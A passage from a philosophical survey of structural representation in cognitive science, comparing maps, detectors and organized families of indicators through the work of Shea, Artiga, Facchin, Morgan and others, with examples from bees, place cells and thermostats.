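Shea holds that a system exploits a structural correspondence only if the relation among the vehicles affects later computation or behaviour. Some component has to be sensitive to that relation. In the surveyor's case, that component is the ruler, which measures the gap between two dots. A different gap would lead to a different answer.

As with the navigating network, a researcher can test whether a system relies on relations by disturbing them while each vehicle still stands for the same object. In Artiga's version of the test, the system passes if it then does worse. Suppose the surveyor had drawn the oak 3 centimetres above the gate instead of 4. Each dot would still stand for the same place, but she would measure about 4.2 centimetres between the well and the oak and think they were 420 metres apart. This mistake shows that she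 was using the relations among the dots. If someone rearranged the lamps on her wall and kept their labels, she would make no new mistakes, because she was not using the relations among the lamps.

A system can pass this test without meeting Shea's requirement. Artiga's example is a bee that learns to associate yellow flowers with nectar. The bee has one state for yellow and another for nectar, and learning strengthens the connection between them. This connection corresponds to a dependable link in the world, since yellow flowers of a certain kind keep producing nectar. If a child paints the flowers in a garden pink, the bees there learn to associate pink with nectar instead, and they search in vain once the paint is gone. The bee's success therefore depends on whether the connection matches a lasting link. But although activity passes along the connection, probably nothing in the bee responds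 to the connection's strength.

Artiga's example of a case that meets the requirement comes from a hypothesis about how the brain keeps track of which features belong together. When someone sees a yellow circle and a green square, cells in different areas respond to the colours and the shapes. According to the hypothesis, the cells for "yellow" and "circle" fire in synchrony because both features belong to one object, and other cells, called coincidence detectors, respond when signals arrive together. The relation "fires in synchrony with" then corresponds to "belongs to the same object as", and the coincidence detectors are sensitive to it.

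In one experiment, researchers recorded from two cells in a visual area of a monkey's brain. The cells fired in step when a single bar crossed both of their receptive fields (the parts of the visual field to which they respond), but not when two separate bars crossed them. This result supports the claim that relations between cells correspond to relations between the things they represent. Whether the brain uses this correspondence depends on what the coincidence detectors do, and Artiga says the role of these rhythms is still speculative.

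In his 2024 book *Concepts at the Interface*, Shea defines a structural representation as a complex representation in which a relation among the vehicles itself represents a relation among the things represented. Heemskerk and Piccinini's *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs* compares this with an older, looser definition by the psychologist Randy Gallistel. Gallistel's definition requires relations among the vehicles to mirror relations among the things represented, but the relations among the vehicles need not represent anything themselves.

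The contour lines on a hiking map satisfy Shea's definition, because closer lines mean steeper ground. Once a mapmaker has used closeness for steepness, she cannot also use it for the type of soil. In a sentence, however, we can join almost any subject to almost any predicate, so Shea concludes that joining them is not a form of structural representation. Heemskerk and Piccinini reply that it is one on either definition, because the relation between "that orange" and "is round" corresponds to the relation between the orange and its roundness. If they are right, even language-like thought is structural, and the structural account would be much less useful for distinguishing one kind of representation from another.

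### One complex vehicle or many alternative ones

O'Brien and Opie's definition refers to a set of objects that serve as vehicles, which can be read in two ways. Gładziejewski applies the definition to the parts of a single vehicle, such as the bends in a groove. As Facchin reads them, O'Brien and Opie apply it to the many states that a network can be in. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but a groove has all its bends at once, while a network can be in only one of its states at a time.

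Facchin uses this difference, among others, to separate four things that philosophers have called structural representations.

| | What has the structure | Which relations matter | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map | One complex vehicle, through its parts | Relations among the parts, such as distance | The groove in the car |
| Simulation | A system of alternative computational states | Which state leads to which | The program that tracks a shop's stock |
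| Space | A system of alternative states of an indicator | The order or similarity of the possible states | The levels of a thermometer |
| Dynamics | A system of alternative states, as they occur over time | Which state occurs before which, and how long after | The sensor on a garage door |

Of the four, only structural maps involve a single vehicle that resembles its target. Cummins's 1996 theory and Gładziejewski's account are about maps. Cummins's earlier theory and Ramsey's defence of classical computation are about simulations.

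A structural space requires an indicator whose states come in degrees. In a thermometer, higher levels correspond to higher temperatures, so the order of the possible levels mirrors the order of the temperatures. Facchin also classes Churchland's state spaces as structural spaces, since a trained network works like a very complicated indicator. A simulation does not need this order. A computer can use the digits "10101" for a smaller quantity than "101", as long as its states follow one another correctly.

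Structural dynamics require even less. A sensor that only registers whether something is in the doorway has two states. If it works, it switches on when a car arrives and off when the car leaves, so the timing of its states matches the timing of events in the doorway. A simulation's timing need not match that of the process it simulates. A biologist can simulate a million years of evolution in an afternoon, and the simulation is useful because it runs so much faster than evolution. Facchin finds nobody who clearly defends the dynamics conception, though he thinks his own earlier work relied on it.

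Alternative states meet Shea's requirement less easily than the parts of a map do. Two dots on a map exist at the same time, so a ruler can measure the distance between them. A thermometer cannot read 20 and 30 degrees at once, so a system can respond to the difference between those levels only if it has some way of making both available together, such as a memory.

Bees may have structural representations. Artiga describes a widely accepted theory on which a bee that finds food near a landmark stores a snapshot of the view from that spot. When it returns, it compares the snapshot with what it sees and flies in whatever direction makes the two more alike. Researchers disagree about how the bee computes the difference between the two views, but on each of their models, that difference stands for the distance between two places, and the bee uses it to steer. The bee needs memory to make this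 comparison because its visual system can't be in both states at once.

The place cells along a track fit either description. One cell fires at three metres and another at five, and they don't normally fire together because the rat is in only one place at a time. But the cells' tendencies to activate one another persist wherever the rat is. The whole network of connected cells can be treated as one vehicle, a single map. Anyone who instead treats each cell's firing as a vehicle has a system of alternative states, and must explain how the rat's brain could respond to the relation between a firing cell and a silent one.

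## The view that detectors are simple structural representations

When a place cell works, it fires while the rat is in one part of the track and stays silent while the rat is elsewhere. Some philosophers think this is a small structural correspondence, since the difference between these two states matches a difference between the rat's positions. They conclude that detectors are simple structural representations. If they are right, the indicator account and the structural account describe one kind of representation, and examples differ only in how much structure they have.

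### An oil light and a fuel gauge

In 2014 Morgan defended the view that detectors are simple structural representations with examples from a car's dashboard. The needle of a fuel gauge has many possible positions, and their order matches the order of the possible amounts of fuel. An oil light is only ever on or off. Morgan points out that both are measuring instruments, even though the gauge may seem to be a model of the tank and the light a mere detector. Something can measure a quantity only if relations among its states match relations among the quantity's values. The light also meets this condition, but it can distinguish fewer values than the gauge.

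Morgan extends the point to neural representation by comparing Gallistel's theory with Dretske's. For Gallistel, a system represents a target if the two are homomorphic, the target's causal influence sustains the homomorphism, and the system guides behaviour towards the target. For Dretske, a state that represents a condition must covary with it and control behaviour because of that covariance. Only Gallistel's theory explicitly requires a homomorphism, but Morgan argues that covariance always brings one with it, because if a state changes reliably with the world, its changes match the world's. If so, whatever satisfies one theory would also satisfy the other.

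His main biological example is the circadian clock, a biochemical rhythm of about 24 hours that daylight keeps in step with day and night. Gallistel and Dretske both accept it as a representation. A Somalian cavefish, whose ancestors lived without sunlight for millions of years, has a similar mechanism with a period of 47 hours. Day and night do not affect it, so neither theory counts it as representing them.

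The comparison is a problem for Ramsey, who rejects detectors but accepts structural representations. In one of his examples against detectors, someone plants a tree for its shade. This person relies on how the tree's shadow depends on the sun, but doesn't use the shadow to learn where the sun is. Morgan replies that the shadow's length also has a structural correspondence with the sun's height, so if the example counts against detectors, it counts equally against structural representations.

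Morgan also claims that the two notions cover exactly the same cases, but this claim is less secure. It relies on Gallistel's causal condition, which other structural accounts lack. The groove in Cummins's car steers the car because it resembles the track, but its shape does not vary with anything, so it is not a detector. At best, Morgan has shown that detectors are structural representations, not that all structural representations are detectors.

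### A spring that becomes a switch

Nirshberg and Shapiro (2021) need only the weaker claim. They imagine a scale whose spring lengthens by a centimetre at each whole gram and not at all in between. Weights of 3.2 and 3.7 grams stretch the spring equally, but a greater length always means a heavier weight, and a grocer could use the scale to weigh potatoes. They also argue that the two accounts face the same difficulties over causation and determinacy.

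A second spring lengthens only at every 2 grams, so it is the same length at 2 grams as at 3. Others lengthen at every 4, 8 or 16 grams. The last spring in the series lengthens only when the weight reaches 100 kilograms, by a centimetre, so it has two lengths and works as a switch. Nirshberg and Shapiro argue that if the first spring resembles weight in its structure, so do the others, because each differs from the one before only in coarseness.

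The definition of structural correspondence supports Nirshberg and Shapiro. We can map the last spring's shorter length to weights below 100 kilograms and its greater length to weights of 100 kilograms or more. One length is then greater than the other exactly when it maps to the heavier range of weights. They do not claim that this correspondence is enough for representation, since they also require a system to exploit it.

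But small steps can add up to a large change: a man who loses one hair at a time eventually becomes bald, although no single hair makes the difference. Morgan considers this comparison and accepts that some homomorphisms are richer than others, but he denies that richness separates representations from everything else. This is a reasonable answer to Ramsey, though it leaves open whether a switch's resemblance to its target contributes anything beyond its covariance with that target.

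### A thermostat with scrambled shapes

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that a detector can work even if the relations among its states don't mirror those among the things it detects. Many thermostats contain a strip made of two metals, which bends as the room warms. Its shape at 33°C is normally more like its shape at 34°C than its shape at 17°C. They imagine changing the strip so that its shape at 33°C is more like the one at 17°C. The relations among the shapes then no longer mirror those among temperatures, but the thermostat works as before, as long as each shape occurs at its own temperature and sets the furnace correctly for that temperature. A map with scrambled distances, by contrast, would mislead its user.

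The example works only for an unusual thermostat. Suppose that the tip of an ordinary strip moves one millimetre per degree, and that the furnace runs until the tip reaches a contact at 20 millimetres. In a room at 33°C, the tip of the scrambled strip might be at only 18 millimetres, so the furnace would keep running. To prevent this, someone would have to replace the single contact with a separate one for each shape. The device would then rely on a list that pairs each shape with a furnace setting.

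An ordinary thermostat also has a dial, which moves the contact to the chosen temperature. The furnace responds to whether the tip has reached the contact, and this relation between two positions matches the relation between the actual and chosen temperatures. If we count the contact's position as a vehicle, the thermostat, a standard example of a detector, seems to use a structural correspondence. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's example shows that a device can detect temperature without using relations among its states, but not that all thermostats work this way.

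Nirshberg and Shapiro instead suggest that the states in any set that controls a furnace correctly must be related to one another as temperatures are, even if we need the right "key" to see it. They compare this to a grid of cells that depicts a square and could still depict it if the cells were laid out in a single row.

For the scrambled strip, the key would be a list that pairs each shape with its temperature. Using the list, we can call two shapes "neighbours" when their temperatures are a degree apart, so the shapes for 33°C and 34°C are neighbours however different they look. But we could write such a list for any one-to-one pairing of shapes with temperatures, and the relation it defined among the shapes would always match the relation among the temperatures. Because the pairing alone guarantees this resemblance, the resemblance adds nothing to covariance.

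To support their answer, Nirshberg and Shapiro would have to show that the furnace uses this relation. They accept a similar demand for the vervet monkeys' alarm calls, agreeing with Shea that the three calls together are not a structural representation, though they think each call is one by itself. The rewired furnace uses the shapes one at a time, as the monkeys use the calls, so the shapes together should not count as a structural representation either.

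A key matters when it is part of the machine. For example, a controller might look up two successive shapes of the metal in a stored table and subtract one temperature from the other to find how fast the room is warming. It would then use a relation that nobody could see in the metal, and an error in the table would make it misjudge the change. Nirshberg and Shapiro are therefore right that a resemblance need not be visible, but being able to write a key for a system does not show that any part of the system uses one.

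### Order in time

In *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, Facchin accepts that the relations among the strip's shapes may be irrelevant, but he thinks the order and timing of the shapes can't be scrambled without causing errors. Suppose a room is at 17°C at eight o'clock, 33°C at nine and 34°C at ten. A working strip takes on the shapes for these temperatures in the same order and an hour apart. If the shapes came in a different order, at least one would occur at the wrong temperature, and the furnace would respond wrongly. Facchin concludes that every detector has a structural correspondence with its target over time, and that any system that relies on a detector relies on this correspondence.

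He also argues that a detector must share some structure with its target. If the order and timing of a detector's states had nothing in common with those of its target, the target could be in any condition when the detector was in a given state. The detector's state would not change the probability of any condition, so it would not indicate anything.

A reviewer of Facchin's article suggested litmus paper as a counterexample. Someone dips a strip in a liquid, takes it out and dilutes the liquid. This changes the liquid's acidity but not the strip's colour, and we may still want to call the strip an indicator. Facchin replies that the strip is now indicating wrongly, and that the match in timing returns when someone dips it again.

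His reply shows why this correspondence does not help settle the dispute. The match in timing fails and returns together with the indication. A researcher therefore cannot change the timing alone to test whether a system relies on it, because moving a state to a different time also separates it from the condition it indicates. Facchin can fairly call the match structural, and he says himself that indication is a case of structural similarity. But then the covariance also explains anything the similarity explains.

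Facchin and Morgan draw opposite conclusions from the claim that detectors are structural. Morgan uses it to defend detectors against Ramsey. Facchin assumes Ramsey was right about detectors, and infers that structural representations fail the job description challenge too.

### Landmarks, satellites and off-line use

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's other reply is that detectors and structural representations differ in what controls behaviour. They compare detectors to a person crossing a city by a route she has walked many times. She turns left when she sees the church and right at the second crossing, without needing a plan, so her surroundings control what she does. They compare structural representations to a satellite navigation system guiding someone who has never been to the city. Much of the control then comes from inside the device, including predictions based on its stored map.

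Being far from its target does not make a state a structural representation. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that respond to magnetic north and so guide the bacteria towards water without oxygen. The water does not act on the magnets, but the magnets still only react to something outside the bacterium.

A representation with an internal source of control can also work off-line, when its target is absent and is not driving it. Someone can use a navigation system to plan next month's trip, or to consider a route she will never take. Off-line use is not essential on this view, since the system also guides a person who is already walking. Internal control is not enough either. The system must also succeed because its internal changes resemble what would happen in the world.

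Facchin answers that detectors can start behaviour from within. One of his examples is a robot that Harvey and colleagues designed by simulated evolution to follow a moving target. When the target was out of view, the robot turned on the spot to look for it. The unit for a touch sensor in the robot's network started this search without outside input, by feeding its own noisy output back to itself until the signal was strong enough. The noise did not depend on the target's location, so the robot would have started turning in the same way wherever the target had gone. The example shows that a detector can be an internal source of control, but not that it can stand in for an absent target as a map does.

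His example of a smoke alarm is more difficult for the structural account. The alarm hangs from the ceiling of a place where fires also produce a heavy, toxic smoke, which stays near the floor after the fire is out, where the detector cannot sense it. An engineer therefore adds a capacitor, which stores charge while the fire burns and then keeps the alarm ringing. A longer fire produces more of the heavy smoke and more charge, so the charge indicates how much of this smoke there is, although the smoke never touches the alarm.

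Facchin then adds a second switch and a timer, which turn the alarm off if no heat confirms the fire within a set time, so the device can now correct a false alarm. He argues that the capacitor has all four features that Gładziejewski requires of a structural representation: it resembles its target in structure, guides action through this resemblance, works without contact with the target, and belongs to a system that detects errors. Yet the capacitor seems to be only a battery. It works exactly as it did without the timer, so Facchin sees no reason why the timer should turn it into a representation.

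A defender could reply that a part's function depends on the mechanism around it, as Gładziejewski and Miłkowski believe, so a new circuit can change what a part is for without changing how it works. She could also point out that the capacitor does more than switch on at the right times, because more charge makes the alarm ring longer. More smoke takes longer to clear, so the order of the charges by size matters to the alarm's success. On this reply, the capacitor is a very simple structural representation. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt that Gładziejewski's four features are sufficient.

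Requiring off-line use would exclude the capacitor only if we decided that keeping an alarm ringing is not off-line use. It would also exclude examples that structuralists want to keep. As Morgan notes, the car's groove works only while the car is moving along the track, yet Ramsey uses the groove to show that a mindless system can contain structural representations.

### Two definitions and a cricket

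Artiga thinks the two sides are probably talking past each other, because they understand "using a structural correspondence" differently. On the looser definition, the system uses each vehicle to do its task, and the structural correspondence helps explain why it succeeds. On the stricter definition, the system also uses the relations between the vehicles.

Artiga applies both definitions to the cell in a cricket's ear that responds to the ultrasound of hunting bats. Suppose the cell is either on or off and fires 50 times as fast when it is on, and that the ultrasound has 20,000 times the frequency of background noise. The relation "fires 50 times as fast as" then corresponds to the relation "has 20,000 times the frequency of". The cricket escapes because the cell is on only when there is ultrasound. On the looser definition, this is a structural representation, and he thinks Morgan, Nirshberg,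 Shapiro and Facchin are probably right about structural representations in that sense.

To apply the stricter definition, he imagines injecting the cricket with a substance that makes the cell fire 100 times as fast when on as when off. The cell still turns on when there is ultrasound and off when there isn't. The relation between its two states has changed, but the cricket escapes from bats as often as before, so it was not using that relation. Artiga makes the same point about a light-sensitive cell whose firing rate varies with brightness. The rates follow the same order as the brightnesses, but a list of rates, brightnesses and effects would fully explain how the cell does its job.

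This diagnosis explains much of the disagreement, including the argument over the scrambled strip, but not all of it, because Facchin addresses the stricter definition when he claims that systems are sensitive to the timing of a detector's states. But timing cannot vary independently of covariance, so his argument provides no way to show that a system uses the relation as well as the states.

Structuralists usually hold that structural representations are clear examples of representation and that detectors are not. If detectors count as structural representations under the looser definition, structuralists have to give up one of these claims.

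### Conditions beyond the use of relations

The stricter definition may not give structuralists what they want either. It excludes the cricket's cell but includes the bee's association of a colour with nectar, even though that association might consist of just two connected detectors. Animals learn some associations more easily than others. Pigeons, for example, learn to associate food with a light more easily than with a tone, and danger with a tone more easily than with a light. Artiga takes such preferences as a sign that the learned connections are meant to track real causal links.

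He therefore considers three further conditions: Shea's requirement that some component respond to the relation among vehicles, richness, which he takes from Gallistel, and off-line use. A system is rich if it performs varied mathematical operations on its vehicles, such as adding or ordering them. The numbers on football shirts are not rich in this sense. We can use them to tell whether the player who scored is the one who committed a foul, but it makes no sense to add them.

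| What the system must do | A case that qualifies | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Use each vehicle | The cricket's on-off cell | The rings in a tree, which the tree does not use |
| Also use relations between vehicles | The bee's association of a colour with nectar | The cricket's cell |
| Also have a component that responds to those relations | Cells that fire in synchrony for features of one object | The bee's association |
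| Also perform varied operations on the vehicles | The bee's comparison of a stored view with the current one | Cells that fire in synchrony |
| Also work off-line | A rat's place cells, if it uses their sequences to plan a route | The bee's comparison of views |

Artiga doubts that any row of this table describes what structuralists are looking for. First, the added conditions alone may explain why something counts as a representation. Off-line use is a good reason to call something a representation, because it is hard to explain how an animal deals with an absent object unless something inside the animal stands in for it. The rat's map and the cricket's cell both involve a structural correspondence, but only the map is used off-line. The natural inference is that off-line use, not structure, makes the map such a clear case of representation.

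The inference is persuasive for off-line use and perhaps for richness. It is weaker for Shea's condition, which concerns the use of structure itself. The cricket's cell does not meet that condition, but an ordinary thermostat with a dial seems to, so the condition may not single out sophisticated representations either.

Artiga's second doubt is whether the conditions form a useful scientific category. Such a category usually picks out features that tend to occur together, and he thinks these can easily occur separately. He mentions circadian clocks, which are detectors of the time of day and can keep time for some days without light. This example is not clear enough for his purpose, because a clock in the dark stays accurate only if its phases follow one another at the pace of the day, and a structuralist can therefore say that it simulates the day. The cells that fire in synchrony are better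 evidence for his doubt, because they meet Shea's condition without being rich. The structuralist could accept this and rely on Shea's condition alone, without claiming that richness or off-line use comes with it.

### How much a matching order adds

None of these authors calculates how much a matching order adds to covariance, but a simple count gives some idea. Suppose a detector has as many states as there are temperatures to detect, and each state occurs at exactly one temperature. The states then covary perfectly with the temperatures, however the two are paired. Arrange the states by length and the temperatures from cold to hot. A pairing preserves betweenness if one state lies between two others exactly when its temperature lies between theirs. A strip that shortens as the room warms can therefore preserve betweenness just as well as one that lengthens.

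For n states there are n! possible pairings, where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. With two or more states, only the pairing that keeps the order and the one that reverses it preserve betweenness, so their share is 2/n!.

| States | One-to-one pairings | Pairings that preserve betweenness | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 120 | 2 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 2 | 0.00006% |

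When a detector has only two states, no state lies between others, so no one-to-one pairing of its states with two ranges of weight can get the order wrong. The last spring in Nirshberg and Shapiro's series does resemble weight, but any switch that covaried perfectly with the same two ranges would resemble it equally well, so the resemblance adds nothing to the covariance. With five states, 118 of the 120 possible perfect detectors lack the matching order, so a detector with that order resembles weight in a way that covariance did not guarantee.

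The count partly supports the view that the difference is one of degree. The share falls with each added state, and there is no number of states at which a scale becomes a map. The only break is between two states and three, because betweenness requires at least three states. Nirshberg and Shapiro's series crosses this break when it reaches the switch.

However, the count measures only how much order is available to a system, not whether the system uses it. Imagine two thermostats with identical strips that each take ten shapes, in the same order as the temperatures. One thermostat has a separate contact for each shape, and the other has a single contact that moves with a dial. If an engineer scrambled the shapes, she could make the first thermostat work as before by moving each contact to the new position of its shape. No position of the single contact would make the second work at every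 dial setting. The strips have the same amount of structure, but only the second thermostat depends on it. This is a difference in kind between two ways of using a vehicle, and it can't be discovered by examining the strips alone.

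## The view that ordered families of indicators are a third kind

A honeybee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the bees that watch fly out to look for it. More waggles mean that the nectar is farther away. One rule covers every dance, unlike in a thermostat with a separate contact for each shape of its strip. But the bees don't compare one dance with another, the way a surveyor measures the gap between two dots on a map. In 2017 Peter Godfrey-Smith introduced the word "organization" for what the dance has and a list lacks. Shea (2023), in *Organized representations forming a computationally useful processing structure*, argues that philosophers have confused organization with structural representation, and he treats the dance as a separate case between lists and maps.

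### Lanterns, alarm calls and dances

Godfrey-Smith's example of a system without organization is the lantern signal of the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church was to hang one lantern in the tower if the British army came by land and two if it came by sea, and Paul Revere would see the lanterns and prepare accordingly. The signal works because the sexton's rule for hanging lanterns fits Revere's rule for reading them. Two lanterns are more than one, but the sea is not more of anything than the land, and the opposite code would have worked just as well if both men had known it.

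Shea calls such a system nominal. Its signals are like names in that it matters only whether two of them are the same or different, not how similar they are. "Pam" sounds more like "Sam" than like "Zadie", but we can't infer anything about the three people from that.

Now suppose the sexton had used a lantern's brightness to show the army's size. This system would have been organized, since similar brightnesses would have meant armies of similar size, and Revere could have interpreted a brightness he had never seen before.

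Both kinds of system occur in nature. The vervet monkeys' alarm calls are nominal. A monkey looks up when it hears the eagle call, looks down at the snake call and climbs at the leopard call. Camp (2021), in her review *Representation in Cognitive Function by Nicholas Shea*, points out that the monkeys could just as well have had one call or thirteen, each with its own mechanism. The mantis shrimp's colour vision may also be nominal. According to Shea, the shrimp plausibly has a separate detector for each of a dozen colours but no common scale on which some colours are closer together than others.

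The bee dance is organized, because one mechanism in the watching bees handles every dance. The angle of the dance also shows them the direction of the nectar. Camp notes that the rules for distance and direction work independently, and that it is merely convenient for the bee to follow both in one dance.

Shea defines a family of representations as a set of alternatives that exclude one another, as a dance of two waggles excludes a dance of three. The family is organized if and only if one systematic function gives the contents of all its members and, as a result, similar vehicles represent similar contents. Requiring a single function rules out coincidental similarity. If thirteen detectors had evolved separately, similar detectors might happen to respond to similar things, but the similarity would play no part in giving them their contents.

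Ruth Millikan argues that even the simplest alarm call has a hidden structure. A call means that there is danger here and now, so the time and place of the call correspond to the time and place of the danger. If so, it is doubtful that any natural signals are purely nominal. In *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020) agree that the time of a call contributes to its content. But they reply that the receiver does not need a rule for interpreting the time, because a monkey that treats the call as a sign of danger will respond at once. It would need a rule if the call meant danger at the same time next week. The reply is good because it applies to time and place the same requirement of use that Shea applies to relations among vehicles.

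### Relations that carry content

Shea distinguishes organized families from structural representations by asking whether a relation between vehicles itself carries content, and whether that relation helps to causally explain the processing. The distance between two dots on the surveyor's map meets both conditions.

Suppose that each waggle stands for 100 metres. Dances of five and three waggles then differ by two waggles, and the nectar sources they indicate differ in distance by 200 metres. But each bee responds only to the number of waggles in a single dance and not to the difference between dances, so the relation between dances does not represent anything. Shea calls the dance "merely" organized because maps are organized too.

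His main example from the brain is the representation of number. Some neurons fire faster when an animal sees more items. Suppose, for simplicity, that two such neurons fire at five spikes per second for each item, and that a third neuron fires at the sum of their rates. Write r for a neuron's rate and n for the number it represents:

n₃ = r₃/5 = (r₁ + r₂)/5 = n₁ + n₂

If the first neuron fires at 15 spikes per second and the second at 20, the third fires at 35. It therefore represents 7, the sum of 3 and 4.

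The third neuron responds to two vehicles at once, but Shea denies that it uses a relation between them. Its rate depends on the other two rates, but the relation between those rates is not a vehicle and has no separate effect. Rates of 10 and 25 would also make the third neuron fire at 35, although they are much farther apart.

The case is harder if another neuron compares the two rates, firing only when the first is higher, and the animal then chooses the first pile of food. This neuron responds to the relation "fires faster than", which corresponds to "is more numerous than". By Shea's test, this looks like a structural representation, although its vehicles are the same two neurons. Shea could reply that the rates are just two inputs and that only the output represents the comparison. But we could describe a ruler on a map in the same way, with the positions of two dots as inputs and a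 distance as the output. It seems better to accept that the same vehicles can be merely organized for one consumer and structural for another.

Organized families are a subdivision of indicators, not a third kind with its own source of content. Shea thinks that most of them get their content from covariance, as other indicators do. He divides the detectors that Ramsey attacked into nominal and organized ones, and considers most of the standard examples organized. How much this subdivision matters depends on what organization enables a system to do.

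### The benefits of organization

An organized system needs fewer mechanisms than a nominal one, which needs a separate mechanism for every quantity. It also extends to new cases. Even if no bee found nectar at 400 metres while the dance was evolving, a bee that found some there today could dance four waggles, and the others would fly the right distance.

Organization also limits the damage from noise. If noise raises the third neuron's rate from 35 to 37, the neuron represents 7.4 instead of 7, which will seldom matter to an animal choosing the larger of two piles. By contrast, a vervet that mistakes one alarm call for another may look up when it should climb.

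Shea says that philosophers had already recognised these three benefits, and he adds a fourth, that organized families can interact to perform useful computations. The addition circuit needs only one rule, that the third rate is the sum of the other two. A nominal code would need a table of 55 entries to add any two numbers from 1 to 10, even if each pair were listed only once, and every new number would require more entries.

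Organization is not enough for this benefit. Suppose each input neuron fired at 10 spikes per second with no items to count, plus 5 more for each item. Similar rates would still stand for similar numbers, but the rates for 3 and 4 would be 25 and 30, and their sum, 55, would stand for 9 instead of 7. The rule that relates rates to numbers has to suit the operation the next neuron performs.

This raises an opposite worry, which Shea considers, that any process could perform almost any computation if we assigned contents to its vehicles cleverly enough. For example, if rates were proportional to the logarithms of numbers, adding the rates would multiply the numbers. If every circuit were suited to every computation, calling a circuit suited to addition would be uninformative.

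Shea answers by restricting the assignments. The similarities among vehicles must affect how the processing unfolds, and each vehicle must stand in an exploitable relation, such as covariance, to its proposed content. If the two input rates covary with the numbers of items in two groups, the circuit is suited to adding those numbers. If the rates also covary with the groups' surface areas, it is suited to adding those too. Shea does not claim that these two restrictions leave only one content, though the animal's task may narrow the choice. The restrictions are enough for his purpose because a circuit suited to only some computations is not trivially useful.

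### Five cells and three consumers

An invented example shows how much depends on the consumer. Five cells respond most strongly at places 1 to 5 along a track, with one metre between neighbouring places. When a rat stands at place 3, their activities are

(0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0)

Suppose three rats have identical cells, with identical tuning, but different consumers.

The first rat's consumer is a lookup table that gives each cell its own action. When cell 2 is the most active, the rat presses a lever, and when cell 3 is the most active, it drinks. The system is nominal because the table does not use the fact that place 2 is next to place 3.

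The second rat has an averaging reader. The reader assigns a value to each cell, normally the cell's preferred place, and weights it by the cell's activity. Write aᵢ for the activity of cell i and xᵢ for the value assigned to it:

position = Σ aᵢxᵢ / Σ aᵢ

For a rat at place 3, the activities add up to 1, and the reader gives

0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 = 3

Now swap the values assigned to cells 2 and 5. Cell 2 still fires most at place 2, but the reader treats its activity as evidence for place 5:

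0.25 × 5 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 = 3.75

The averaging reader is now wrong about place 3, although cell 3 and its value are unchanged. If we swapped two actions in the lookup table instead, the first rat would make mistakes at places 2 and 5 but behave correctly at place 3. The averaging reader spreads the error because it combines neighbouring cells, and so relies on a systematic assignment of values to all of them.

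This systematic assignment has the benefits Shea describes. Halfway between places 3 and 4, the activities might be (0, 0.125, 0.375, 0.375, 0.125), which the reader turns into 3.5. The lookup table has no entry for that position. If noise changes the pattern at place 3 to (0, 0.4, 0.35, 0.25, 0), the reader gives 2.85, which is still close to 3. But cell 2 is now the most active, so the first rat presses the lever instead of drinking.

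The second rat's system is merely organized. Its vehicles are whole patterns of activity, which occur one at a time, and similar patterns stand for similar positions. The reader turns each pattern into a position without comparing that pattern to any other.

The third rat has a planner that works while the rat is resting. Links connect the cells in the order 1-2-3-4-5 and carry activity only during rest, so they don't affect the cells' tuning on the track. To find how far place 4 is from place 1, the planner activates cell 1 and counts the three steps it takes for activity to reach cell 4. Each link represents that two places are next to each other, and the planner depends on the links, so this system is structural. Shea thinks rats' place cells work in a broadly similar way.

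Relinking the cells in the order 1-5-3-4-2 makes the planner put places 1 and 2, which are a metre apart, four steps apart instead of one. It also puts places 1 and 5 one step apart instead of four. If there is food at places 2 and 5, a rat at place 1 will choose the food at place 5 as the nearer. Six of the ten distances between places are now wrong.

| Change, with each cell's tuning left alone | Lookup table | Averaging reader | Planner |
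|---|---|---|---|
| Move the cells in the tissue but keep their connections | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Swap the values assigned to cells 2 and 5 | No such values | Reads place 3 as 3.75 | No such values |
| Relink the cells as 1-5-3-4-2 | No effect | No effect | Puts places 1 and 2 four steps apart |

A researcher who recorded the cells as the rats ran would find the same tuning curves in all three animals, and the cells would carry the same amount of information about position. Covariance alone therefore does not determine which kind of representation is present. If a single rat had all three consumers, which is possible, the same five cells would belong to a nominal, an organized and a structural system at once.

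Camp's comparison of three ways a rat might plan a route shows a limit of the relinking test. In the first, the brain keeps a list of connected pairs of cells, assembles routes from it one at a time and labels each route with a number for its length. In the second, it replays remembered sequences, joins them into routes and measures how long each route lasts. In the third, activity spreads from the starting cell through the whole network until it reaches the goal, and the cells that don't lead to the goal then switch off.

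All three would go wrong if the connections were wrong, so they would fail the planner's test in much the same way. But Camp thinks only the third clearly treats the network as a single map. The other two might use a series of separate representations, which can fail in their own ways, such as through a copying error or an incomplete search. They also produce stable records of individual routes, which the third does not. Camp agrees with Shea that the connections matter to the rat, but concludes that his contrast between organized and structural systems is "not yet conclusive" for this case. Her objection shows that a mistake after relinking is evidence that a system uses relations, but not that those relations belong to one complex representation.

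### A square made of scattered cells

Nirshberg and Shapiro, who regard detectors as simple structural representations, also argue that the consumer matters, but their example is a picture. They imagine a sheet of brain cells in four rows and four columns, each cell either on or off, in which four cells in the middle are on and form a square. They argue that the same sixteen cells can still depict a square when arranged in a single row, or in no apparent order, if the processes that read them treat the right cells as neighbours. The idea comes from the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn, who called such representations quasi-pictorial.

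Conversely, a pattern that looks like a square to us might depict a diamond if the system treated cells above one another in the sheet as standing for points on a diagonal. So how the cells look to an observer does not determine what they depict.

On this point Nirshberg and Shapiro agree with Shea, who holds that place cells are ordered by how they activate one another. But the scattered cells do not show that every array of indicators is a structural representation, because two different readers could recognise the square. One could store the complete pattern, with those four cells on and the other twelve off, and use it as a name for the square. The other could move from one cell to the cell that its own wiring makes the right-hand neighbour, then to the neighbour below, and check whether each is on.

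Both readers would respond correctly to the square in the middle. But a square of this size can occupy nine positions in the sheet, and the first reader would need a stored pattern for each, while the second could use one procedure for all nine. If someone rewired the neighbours, only the second would start to confuse squares with other shapes. Scattering the cells preserves all the information, but it does not show whether anything uses the relations that make the pattern a square.

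### One kind under two names

Shea and his critics mostly argue about detectors and maps, while Maley's *Structural Representation Is Analog Representation* starts from devices such as thermometers and hourglasses. Maley argues that structural and analog representation are the same kind of thing, which would remove the boundary between an ordered family of indicators and a map.

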